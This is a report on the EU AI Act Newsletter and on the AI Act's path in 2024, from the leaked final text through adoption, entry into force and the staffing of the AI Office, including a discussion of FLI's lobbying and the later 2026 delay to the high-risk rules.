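# The EU AI Act Newsletter in 2024: from the leaked final text to the start of the Code of Practice

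## The newsletter, its publisher and the law it followed

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a free email newsletter about the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, writes it about every two weeks for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies and lobbies on AI law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on it in December 2023, and it became law on 1 August 2024. That year the Commission also set up an AI Office to supervise the makers of the most versatile AI models, and independent experts began to draft a Code of Practice for those makers.

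### What the Act regulates

The Act has one set of rules for AI systems, based on how people use them, and a separate framework for general-purpose AI models, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Pillsbury.

The Act's rules for AI systems have four tiers. The lowest tier covers systems such as spam filters, which carry no duties. The next covers systems such as chatbots. Their providers (the companies or bodies that develop a system and place it on the EU market) must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and some AI-generated content needs a label. High-risk systems carry heavy duties, including risk management and human oversight. The Californian news site Piedmont Exedra listed health care, hiring and the award of government benefits as areas where the high-risk label applies. The top tier covers uses the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition at school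 and at work, and some kinds of predictive policing. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave companies more time to prepare for the high-risk duties but did not change the rules for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, fits badly into these tiers because it has no single use. Article 3 of the Act defines it as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its provider markets it, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release.

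The same article defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced of these models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, in addition to completing the paperwork required of every general-purpose provider. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, saw this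 as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. They also thought it unsettled whether the rules were enforceable, democratically legitimate and future-proof.

### Author, rhythm and readers

FLI began its EU work in 2021, when it hired Uuk and Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat. The newsletter was running by 18 February 2022, when Jones (2022), in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter*, invited readers to subscribe. Ten weeks later Jones (2022), in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter*, recommended it as especially useful now that Melissa Heikkilä had stopped writing POLITICO's newsletter AI: Decoded. FLI calls its own newsletter "biweekly", here meaning every second week, and the issue numbers roughly match. Issue #52 is dated 14 May 2024, and Uuk marked the hundredth, The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026), on 20 April 2026, 48 issues and just under 101 weeks later.

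All the subscriber figures come from FLI or from Uuk himself, and none dates from 2024. Taylor Jones's *Italian* (2024), a page on FLI's website about the Act, showed "over 36,000" in May 2025. Uuk (2025) gave a figure of more than 47,000 when he announced issue #86 that September, and his staff biography, Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*, gave 50,000 by September 2026. But the web pages lag behind, and another page on the same site, Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), still showed 40,000 in July 2026. The 36,000 may therefore have been some months old in May 2025, and it is only a reasonable guess that the list was in the thirty thousands by the end of 2024. On the same pages FLI calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers on the AI Act". This may be true, but the subscriber figures don't show how many subscribers are policymakers or how many open the email.

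The newsletter also has an audio edition, narrated by TYPE III AUDIO. Uuk's podcast, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, starts with #52, and most of the 2024 episodes last seven or eight minutes. The episode descriptions preserve the opening paragraphs of each issue. This report's account of the newsletter's 2024 coverage is based on those openings, from #52 in May to #67 in December, and on the full text of #60. For January to April, it uses official documents and press reports to describe events and makes no claims about what Uuk told his subscribers.

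### How an issue is built

Each issue opens with a one-line summary and a sentence of welcome that names FLI. The "Legislative Process" section then covers news from the EU institutions and national governments. Under "Analyses", Uuk summarises other people's articles, reports and studies, usually in a paragraph each. He was already using both headings in December 2022, in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022). Other sections appear only in some issues. The outlines in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter* show a section on the AI Office in #53 and #54 and one on jobs in #66, the issue Uuk titled "Huge Edition".

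The balance between legislative news and analyses changes with the legislative calendar. In the narration of #55, from June 2024, legislative news takes a little over a minute and the analyses nearly seven. In #58, which announced the Act's entry into force, legislative news takes up more than half the running time.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #60*, of 2 September 2024, had five items of analysis and no legislative news. Uuk led with a report by Jacob Wulff Wold of Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, on the Californian bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers who trained a model with more than $100 million worth of computing to publish and follow a safety and security plan aimed at preventing "critical harm". This meant mass casualties or material damage above $500 million.

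Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who soon afterwards became one of the chairs of the Code of Practice, had praised the bill and advised the EU to draw on it when implementing its own Act. Some experts thought a Californian law would help Brussels by making the Act look less like a measure against American firms and by lowering compliance costs for companies active in both places. Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, arguing that it could endanger open-source AI and drive innovation out of California. Other critics objected that it regulated the technology itself rather than its applications.

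The other four items came from quite different quarters:

- Kai Zenner, who ran the office of a member of the European Parliament, and the consultant Cornelia Kutterer had written in Euronews about the choice of chairs for the Code.
- The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had advised campaign groups on how to press for tightly drawn bans and for narrow exemptions in national security and migration.
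- Researchers at Stanford had counted 25 requirements for general-purpose AI in the Act. Most were disclosures to governments or to firms downstream, and only one, a summary of the training data, was a disclosure to the public. By their reckoning eight existing models had used enough computing in training to count as posing systemic risk; Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the developers.
- A staff writer for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, had collected complaints from industry about how the Act would fit with existing EU law. A manager at the drug company Roche worried about having to treat all of its AI systems alike.

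Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 later in 2024 and set up a working group, whose March 2025 report became the basis of a successor, SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It binds only the developers of the largest and most powerful systems, whereas the EU Act also covers organisations that merely use AI, according to IAPP's *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*.

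### A publisher that lobbies

FLI is open about working on the law that its newsletter covers. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread from January 2022, Brakel and Uuk named a stronger AI Act as one of their two priorities in Europe, along with support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI is listed in the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. It prints its registration number on its AI Act website, in *About us*, and in the podcast's description. The welcome line of #60 names FLI but doesn't mention its advocacy.

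FLI most wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, which the early drafts largely left out. Its president, Max Tegmark, told a hearing in the European Parliament on 21 March 2022 that such systems should have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Otherwise, he argued, liability would shift from the American or Chinese firms that owned the systems to the European companies that used them. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reported the speech and closed the item by recommending Uuk's newsletter.

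Two months later France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed bringing general-purpose systems into the Act. Jones (2022) reported this in *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* under the heading "France backs major FLI position". Shortly before the proposal, FLI had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants at which Uuk explained why and how the EU should regulate these systems. He also co-wrote a Euractiv article arguing that the duties should fall mainly on the developers.

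FLI now says in its biography of Uuk that he "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions" of the Act. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) counts FLI among the most significant players in AI policy in Europe and the United States. Advocacy groups have reason to describe their results generously, and it is hard to tell how much of the final wording came from FLI. By Jones's account of the 2022 hearing, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Catelijne Muller, president of the organisation ALLAI, also argued against leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act.

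Still, Uuk, who chose the items for tens of thousands of subscribers, had campaigned for one chapter of the law and, by his employer's account, had helped to shape it. Any effect would show mainly in which items he picked and put first, because most of each issue is summary and he seldom argues in his own voice. Issue #60 is a fair test. Bengio's advice supplied both the headline and the one-line summary, the bill's opponents came at the end of the item, and Uuk did not tell readers where FLI stood on the bill. But the subject was an obvious choice that month. The Tech Brief's *Brussels boots on the ground in San Francisco*, a podcast episode by Wulff Wold, also covered the Commission's contacts with Californian legislators, and nine days after #60, Davies's *A big win for the EU?* (2024) compared the bill with the Act for Euronews. A smaller case is #52, whose summary line advertised free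 tools for navigating the text of the Act. FLI had its own product in that field, the AI Act Explorer, which Uuk had developed, according to Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri on the AI Act on Luiza's Live Talks* (2024).

Several things count against the worry. Uuk names the author or organisation behind each analysis, so readers can check it. He also includes critics of the Act, sometimes as the lead item. He titled #57 "Bad for Innovation?" and summarised it with start-ups' concern about compliance costs. Issue #59 led with a request by eleven tech industry associations, whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon, for more time to comment on the Code. Earlier, #19 reported the Center for Data Innovation's argument that the draft Act would wrongly class many ordinary products, including smartphones, as high-risk. In 2025, Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*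 reported that Zenner, who had helped to draft the Act, found the final version "vague". The same issue carried an investigation by two campaign groups that accused large tech companies of weakening the Code.

Another weakness is that the newsletter is only about as accurate as the reporting it relies on, which in 2024 came from a handful of specialist journalists, often at Euractiv. In #77, Uuk repeated a Euronews figure of 22 Spanish authorities for the protection of fundamental rights. A reader commented that the number was 12, citing the Spanish government's own list.

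Uuk's choice of what to omit could still be biased. Detecting this would require comparing many consecutive issues with everything published on the Act in the same weeks. Even then, many headlines about general-purpose AI in the autumn of 2024 would be weak evidence of bias, since the Code was the main development at the time. The newsletter is more reliable as a dated record of what subscribers read than as a guide to which parts of the Act mattered most.

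### Where the law stood in January 2024

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached their deal on 8 December 2023 after more than 37 hours of talks, Agence Europe reported. The deal settled the main political choices, but officials still had to turn it into a complete legal text. Belgium, which took over the Council presidency from Spain on 1 January 2024, scheduled technical meetings that month for this work. According to Bird & Bird's *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line*, France, Germany and Italy had declined to endorse the agreement before the winter holiday because they had not seen the final text.

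An unofficial copy of that text came out on 22 January. From Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024) and Bird & Bird's *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*, the steps still ahead were these:

1. The member states' ambassadors to the EU, who meet in a committee called Coreper, had to approve the text, probably on 2 February.
2. Lawyer-linguists, the officials who check the wording of EU laws across the official languages, had to revise it.
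3. The responsible committees of the European Parliament would vote, probably in mid-February.
4. The whole Parliament would vote in plenary, probably in April.
5. Ministers had to adopt the text in the Council.
6. The EU would publish it in its Official Journal. The Act would enter into force 20 days later, and its duties would start to apply after that, in stages.

The Parliament and the Council were aiming to finish their votes before the European elections in June.

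## From leaked text to law in force, January to August 2024

The text came out on 22 January in two documents. Luca Bertuzzi, Euractiv's technology editor, posted an 892-page table, and Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the European Parliament, then shared a 258-page consolidated version, as IAPP reported. Bertuzzi called publishing the text a "rather unprecedented decision" and justified it by the public attention the Act was getting.

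The table's four columns held the Commission's original proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement, so a reader could compare the wording across a row and see whose had survived. Caroli's version left out the three earlier texts and could be read like a law. According to Lewis Silkin (2024), its first 82 pages were recitals, the paragraphs before the articles that explain a law's purpose. Before the leak, the last version in general circulation was the one with the Parliament's amendments of June 2023 (Taylor Wessing, 2024), so most outsiders had to judge the December deal from official summaries and press reports.

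The leaked text's timetable for applying the rules and its computing threshold for systemic risk were immediately useful. According to Sidley, the last technical talks had mainly been about the threshold. Under the leaked text, the Commission could also designate models below it, and a later review of the Act would have to reconsider the figure.

Member states received the text on Sunday 21 January, only a day before the public saw it. They discussed it in a technical working party on the Wednesday and got the official version from the Belgian presidency on the Friday. Their ambassadors were to vote a week later, on 2 February, and could only say yes or no. Bertuzzi expected national delegates to concentrate on the key articles because they would not have time for the rest. A Council official told Tech Monitor that two weeks was "exceptionally long" by the standard of earlier laws, and that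 all parties had agreed to the schedule in December. Two weeks may well have been long for the Council, but Bertuzzi (2024) later reported that most governments still had reservations at the working party because they had not had time to analyse the text.

Businesses took the leak as a signal to start preparing. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the advisory firm Forrester, told the technology site TNW that later changes would not affect the Act's substance (*Leaked EU AI Act is 'a wake-up call for organisations'*, 2024). She was right for the rest of the legislative process.

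### The ambassadors' vote

Observers disagreed about how likely the Act was to fail. EU officials saw "no chance" of it, according to Sidley, but Cornelia Kutterer, a consultant, told IAPP after the vote that the Act had "seemed to hang in threads".

France was the main opponent. In late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most powerful models. The three governments did not want to hold back start-ups such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which might one day challenge American companies. The Parliament thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful systems and leave the whole burden on smaller firms. As a compromise, the Act set two levels of duties for these models.

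In January France looked for enough allies to win changes or reject the deal. Under the EU treaties, a blocking minority in the Council requires at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together had enough people and needed only a fourth country. Austria also had reservations, but about data protection, exceptions for the police and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). France therefore had a chance of blocking the deal, but it needed Germany's support.

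Germany dropped its opposition to the text on Tuesday 30 January. Bertuzzi reported that Volker Wissing, the liberal digital minister, was isolated within the governing coalition and had to give way. But Wissing's spokesman described a compromise, in which Germany had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. Bertuzzi's version fits the outcome better, since the adopted law covers medical devices. Italy then decided not to oppose the text either. It had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was high on the agenda.

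That left France, whose ministries disagreed. The economy ministry was critical, but the culture ministry wanted protection for copyright holders and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for law enforcement. Belgium refused to reopen the text or delay the vote, and on 2 February all 27 ambassadors approved the text.

France attached conditions. It wanted the Commission to apply the Act in a way that would protect trade secrets, spare companies excessive high-risk duties and leave room for competitive European models. It also wanted the threshold for systemic risk reconsidered. Slovakia and Austria put their own statements on record. The French economy ministry told Agence Europe that France had come round "because we have been heard", but Akin's *Final EU AI Act Text Gets Crucial Nod from EU Countries* (2024) concluded that the three large countries had failed to win meaningful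 concessions. Akin seems to be right about the wording, because negotiators had settled the operative articles in December. But the Commission still had about 20 pieces of secondary legislation to write, and France could press its conditions while they were being drafted.

A few weeks later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which left some members of the European Parliament (MEPs) feeling vindicated and angry. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak complained that the Act had "almost collapsed" for the sake of "European champions", Techzine reported.

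### From the committees to the Official Journal

The Parliament's internal market committee published the consolidated text on the day of the ambassadors' vote, according to DataGuidance's *EU: AI Act signed by Coreper* (2024). This made the official text public eleven days after the leak. On the day of the vote, the Council also promised by letter to approve the Parliament's position, as the European Parliament (2024) recorded in its resolution. Such a promise covers only the agreed wording, so neither side had much reason to change it after that.

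The internal market and civil liberties committees backed the deal on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act: committees confirm landmark agreement* (2024). The full Parliament approved it on 13 March, about four weeks before the press had expected the vote, on 10 or 11 April. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act: MEPs adopt landmark law* gives the result as 523 in favour and 46 against, with 49 abstentions.

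The Parliament voted before the lawyer-linguists had finished checking the text, so it needed a second step, known as a corrigendum. The new version, published on 16 April, corrected the language, numbering and cross-references, according to DataGuidance. The leaked version had recitals with labels such as 9(b) and 60(q), left over from repeated insertions. The corrected text went before MEPs on 24 April. Nobody objected, which counted as approval, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of 'AI Act' approved by MEPs* (2024).

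Ministers unanimously adopted the Act on 21 May, according to JURIST's *EU officially approves world's first landmark AI legislation* (2024). The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 13 June, the date the law bears, so some timelines, such as the one in *Understanding the EU AI Act* (Gallego Capdevila and Regenhardt, 2025), put formal adoption in June. The EU published the Act in its Official Journal on 12 July, and it entered into force on 1 August.

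### What Uuk's subscribers read

The podcast listing by My Podcast Data begins in May, after the leak and the votes in Coreper and the Parliament. Uuk reported each of the three remaining steps in the first issue after it happened:

| Event | Issue | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Council adoption, 21 May | #53, 28 May | 7 days |
| Publication, 12 July | #57, 22 July | 10 days |
| Entry into force, 1 August | #58, 5 August | 4 days |

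The delays therefore reflect the fortnightly schedule. Someone who needed the news on the day had to get it elsewhere.

Issue #52, a week before the Council's vote, led with the AI Pact, a Commission scheme for companies willing to follow parts of the Act before they had to. The AI Office would run workshops where companies could compare notes on how to prepare. Companies would also make public pledges with actions and timelines, and the Commission would ask them to report on their progress. Uuk returned to the Pact in #62, on 30 September, when more than a hundred companies had signed. All of them had promised to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, find out which of their systems might count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. More than half had also pledged human oversight, measures against risks, or labels on some AI-generated content. The core pledges were modest, since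 any company that expected to fall under the Act would have had to do most of what they covered anyway.

The adoption story in #53 closely followed the Council of the EU's press release, *AI Act* (2024), which presented the law as the first of its kind in the world, a possible global standard, and a way to promote safe and trustworthy AI across the single market while respecting fundamental rights and stimulating investment. Uuk's opening made the same points in slightly different words, then mentioned the exemptions for military and defence uses and for research. This is a reasonable way to write a free digest, and it kept the facts accurate, but it meant that readers got the Council's own description of its achievement as their account of the day's main event.

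Uuk wrote in the summary line of #53 that the Act would enter into force "very soon", but it took another 65 days. Digital Watch's *European Council gives final approval to EU AI Act* had made a similar mistake on 21 May, expecting publication "in the coming days". Uuk had the right month by 25 June, when #55 gave early August as the expected date of entry into force.

Issue #57 opened with "It is official!" and covered the Act's publication in two sentences. The next item, from Euractiv, reported that some MEPs were unhappy with how the Commission was handling key tasks. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, planned a group to monitor how the Commission carried it out. In October, Uuk reported in #64 that Benifei and the Irish MEP Michael McNamara would lead this work.

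Issue #58 opened by stating that the Act "took effect" on 1 August, which could mislead a newcomer. The Act was law from that date, but none of its duties applied until February 2025. The same passage said the Act set clear requirements and kept burdens on business to a minimum. Two weeks earlier, Uuk had led the newsletter with start-ups that disputed both points.

### The dispute over costs

The start-ups in #57 were worried about a lack of clarity as well as compliance costs. The item probably came from a Financial Times article that had reported both complaints the week before. PYMNTS's *EU's AI Legislation* (2024) summarised that article, whose main source was Andreas Cleve, chief executive of Corti, a Danish company that makes an AI assistant for clinicians. Cleve described the cost of compliance as an extra "tax" on small companies, which also had to spend time working out what the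 law meant. European officials acknowledged that compliance could cost a company with 50 employees a six-figure sum. Cleve thought the Act was "a good idea", but that it might make it very hard for ambitious technology companies to succeed in Europe.

Later estimates were of the same order. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* put the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that. The article argued for taking more time over the rules, and its figures apply to a company whose product counts as high-risk. A company of the same size that makes a spam filter would pay almost nothing.

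Some people who had worked on the law agreed that it was unclear. A parliamentary aide told the Financial Times that "time pressure led to an outcome where many things remain open", as quoted in The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance*. The article's examples included how copyright applied to systems like ChatGPT and who would enforce the rules in each country. By some estimates, the EU still needed 60 to 70 pieces of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi and IAPP had counted about 20 in February; the higher figure probably includes guidelines and other documents that are not strictly legislation. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, predicted that Europe would be "hiring lawyers while the rest of the world is hiring coders".

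EU officials replied that clear rules would help innovation. They argued that if the public did not trust AI, Europeans would be slow to adopt it and the EU would fall behind the United States and China. A later defence, an opinion article in Fortune (2025), called the claim that weaker rules would promote innovation a "red herring" spread by big technology companies and their associations. It argued that European start-ups were really held back by the bureaucracy they met when they tried to grow across national borders.

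The two sides were partly talking about different chapters of the Act. The Fortune article mainly defended the rules for general-purpose models, which bind a small number of mostly very large developers. Cleve objected to the high-risk rules, which can bind a company of any size. The first set could be cheap for those developers while the second is expensive for a health-care start-up. The Commission later accepted a good part of the complaint about the high-risk rules.

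### When the rules apply

Mayer Brown (2024) said the first of the Act's duties would apply from 2 February 2025, and the later stages also begin on the second of the month. The table compares these dates with those that would have followed if the Act had entered into force at the end of May 2024, as Agence Europe expected in April.

| Stage | What begins | On the April forecast | In the Act as published | After the 2026 amendment |
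|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Bans | End of November 2024 | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| 9 months | Code of Practice due | End of February 2025 | 2 May 2025 | No change |
| 12 months | Rules for general-purpose models | End of May 2025 | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| 24 months | Most other rules, including those for stand-alone high-risk systems | End of May 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 for these high-risk systems |
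| 36 months | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | End of May 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late publication pushed every stage back by about two months. Other forecasts were also too early. The Council official who spoke to Tech Monitor in January expected both institutions to adopt the Act by April "at the latest", and in March Copyright Agency's *European Parliament approves EU AI Act* (2024) forecast publication in April or May. Akin came closest, forecasting entry into force in late spring or early summer.

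The high-risk dates caused more lasting confusion. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Only AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU laws had a third year. Bertuzzi explained this correctly on 2 February, but other accounts did not make the distinction. When the text leaked, IAPP's research director, Joe Jones, said that high-risk duties would not apply for 36 months, a delay that had apparently gone unnoticed in December. The Parliament's press releases of February and March also gave 36 months for high-risk systems, without qualification, so an employer who relied on them would have planned for a deadline a year too late. In July, The Week wrote that developers had until August 2027.

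Neither date held. On 30 June 2025, dozens of start-ups and investors asked the EU to pause the Act, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that there would be "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", and Uuk put this answer in the summary line of #81 on 8 July. On 17 November, Uuk reported in #90 that the Commission would probably propose delaying key parts of the law by a year.

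The European Commission gave its reasons in the proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act and the bodies that would assess products. The technical standards companies would use to meet the high-risk requirements were not ready, nor were the guidance and compliance tools. The Commission warned that going ahead regardless could significantly raise costs for businesses and slow innovation. The start-ups had said something similar in July 2024, although the Commission blamed the missing standards and authorities rather than the requirements themselves.

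The Parliament wanted fixed new dates and adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as Uuk reported in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. More MEPs voted for this delay than had voted for the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026), dated 20 May, reported the deal with the Council and both new dates. The deal also added a ban on apps that use AI to "undress" people in pictures. Ministers gave final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and the law entered into force on 27 July, Cooley (2026) reported.

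That was six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. If the EU had published the original Act in the spring of 2024, as most people expected, the rules would have begun to apply about two months before the Omnibus was in place. But legislators might have worked faster to meet an earlier deadline.

The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved back 16 months, and the deadline for those built into products moved back 12. The National Law Review (2026) warned companies not to treat this as a general pause, since the bans and the rules for general-purpose models already applied. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because the requirements for high-risk systems were still too demanding and the EU had only given itself more time.

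## Staffing and leading the AI Office

National authorities supervise most of the Act, but the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission has exclusive powers over the providers of these models, according to *European Artificial Intelligence Office* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and it exercises those powers through the Office. If the Office could not find people able to test a model, no national regulator could take over.

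The Office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, and not a separate agency. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February, three months before ministers adopted the Act. The Commission said preparations had to begin as soon as possible. It told the Office to develop ways of testing general-purpose models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible breaches, but also to support faster development and use of trustworthy AI. The decision brought little new money. DG CONNECT had to supply the officials from its existing staff, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, would cover other staff and operating costs.

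### Who would lead it

According to Kroet's Euronews article *Commission to look for head of AI Office*, the Commission said in March 2024 that it would start looking for a head only once the Act had final approval, probably in May. Until then, two existing policy units would do the Office's work under their usual managers. The names already circulating as possible heads were Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal MEP who had led the Parliament's work on the Act with Benifei.

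Three MEPs from the Green, liberal and centre-right groups wanted a more open selection process. In *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, a written question to the Commission dated 11 April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) described their preferred director as an international expert who understood both the technology and its governance and could stand up to "unprecedented lobbying efforts". They asked how the Commission would select the director, how it would attract top candidates and whether they would appear at public hearings in the Parliament. According to Publyon's *The special April edition*, the rumour in Brussels that month was that Sioli would get the job.

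By May the Office was still "understaffed and leaderless", according to Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development*. Sioli told a conference on 15 May that an official communication would follow "in the next couple of weeks". Kroet reported in *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* that other officials thought it might take until after the summer, because the full Commission had to approve the reorganisation and the European elections were close.

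Sioli's forecast was right to the day. On 29 May the Commission announced that she would lead the Office from 16 June. Kroet reports in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that she had been an EU official since 1997 and that the Office was a restructuring of an existing AI department. The announcement came eight days after ministers adopted the Act, which left little time for the kind of search the three MEPs had asked about. But a manager who already knew the staff and the law could start at once, which was an advantage with the Code of Practice due within a year.

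The AI Office was to have 140 staff, and the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of them. CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, a reprint of the announcement, describes the work of the five units. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) names the heads.

| Unit | Work | Head in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Helps member states apply the Act uniformly; contributes to investigations and penalties | Kilian Gross |
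| AI Safety | Identifies systemic risks in very capable models, ways to reduce them, and methods of testing | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and helps to get generative models developed and built into products | Cécile Huet |
| AI for Societal Good | Runs international work on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Tracks investment, encourages companies to adopt AI and supports real-world testing | Małgorzata Nikowska |

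The headline figure of 140 therefore overstates how many people would supervise AI companies, because the first two units do most of the enforcement and the other three mostly promote AI. The plan also included two advisers. Juha Heikkilä became the adviser for international affairs, and the post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty.

### The safety unit and the scientific adviser

On 13 June, Table.Media (2024) relayed a report by the news outlet Contexte that Tudorache would head the AI safety unit. He would have been a natural candidate, since he had argued strongly during the negotiations for a European AI agency or office. But four days later Agence Europe still listed the post as vacant. On 19 December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the job had gone to Delescluse, who had two decades of experience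 in digital policy, and that it had been vacant since the Office was set up. The unit responsible for testing the most capable models thus went 18 months without a permanent head, during which the rules for those models began to apply.

The search for a lead scientific adviser, who would guide the Office's testing and evaluation of general-purpose models, took even longer and caused a public dispute. On 3 September, Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex, in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*, that the Commission wanted to appoint an official from inside the EU institutions, contrary to its original announcement. Uuk covered the "controversy" in #61 on 16 September, drawing on Euractiv.

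Petropoulos and Reddel, of the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argued against an internal appointment in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. They wrote that the EU institutions were very unlikely to employ a scientist of the necessary standing, and that without one the Office would struggle to attract other specialists. They compared the Office with the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. The British institute had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and the American one had recruited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, to lead its safety work.

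The case for an insider rested more on the Commission's circumstances than on science. Petropoulos and Reddel mentioned a suspicion that internal rules made an outside search impossible. The Commission had also recently had trouble hiring a prominent outsider. In 2023 it chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as chief economist for competition matters, but she withdrew after President Emmanuel Macron of France and others objected to her nationality (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). An existing official would have avoided that problem and would not have had to judge a former employer's models, which is a real difficulty with hiring from AI companies. But these advantages would matter only if an official had the expertise.

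On 25 October, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* that the Commission had found nobody suitable inside the institutions and would consider outsiders. Applications were open from 15 November to 13 December, according to the European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) estimated the basic salary at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month. This was good pay for a public post, but Petropoulos and Reddel had warned that a suitable candidate could earn up to seven figures a year at a leading AI company.

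Kroet found that dozens of people had applied, but the Commission had still not chosen anyone in May 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that the post was vacant that December. It eventually went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* dates the appointment to when the EU began to enforce key provisions of the Act. The critics were right about the lack of internal candidates, but opening the competition did not produce an adviser in time for the Code of Practice or for the first year of the rules on models.

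### Job notices in the newsletter

Uuk reported on the Office's leadership and also advertised its vacancies. According to the outlines on My Podcast Data, a section on the AI Office took up the last third of #53 (28 May). The Commission announced Sioli's appointment the next day, so #54 (10 June) was the first issue that could report it. Uuk used that issue's title, summary line and opening item for a recruitment call.

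The call was for seconded national experts, who work at the Commission for a time while their own employers keep paying them. Uuk told readers, in words close to the official notice, that they could help oversee general-purpose models, enforce the Act and liaise with scientists. Few subscribers could have applied, because candidates normally needed at least a year's work for a public administration or intergovernmental organisation and had to apply through their country's representation to the EU, according to the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024). The item gave those who qualified 45 days' notice of the 25 July deadline.

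The posts in #67, on 16 December, which Uuk titled "More Jobs at the AI Office", were open to many more people. The Commission wanted legal and policy officers with at least three years' experience in EU digital law or policy. They had to be EU citizens, and their one-year contracts could be extended to a total of six years, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). The Office was growing slowly. According to the same notice, recruitment from its first calls, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, was still under way nine months after they opened. The Commission had received more than 500 applications by May.

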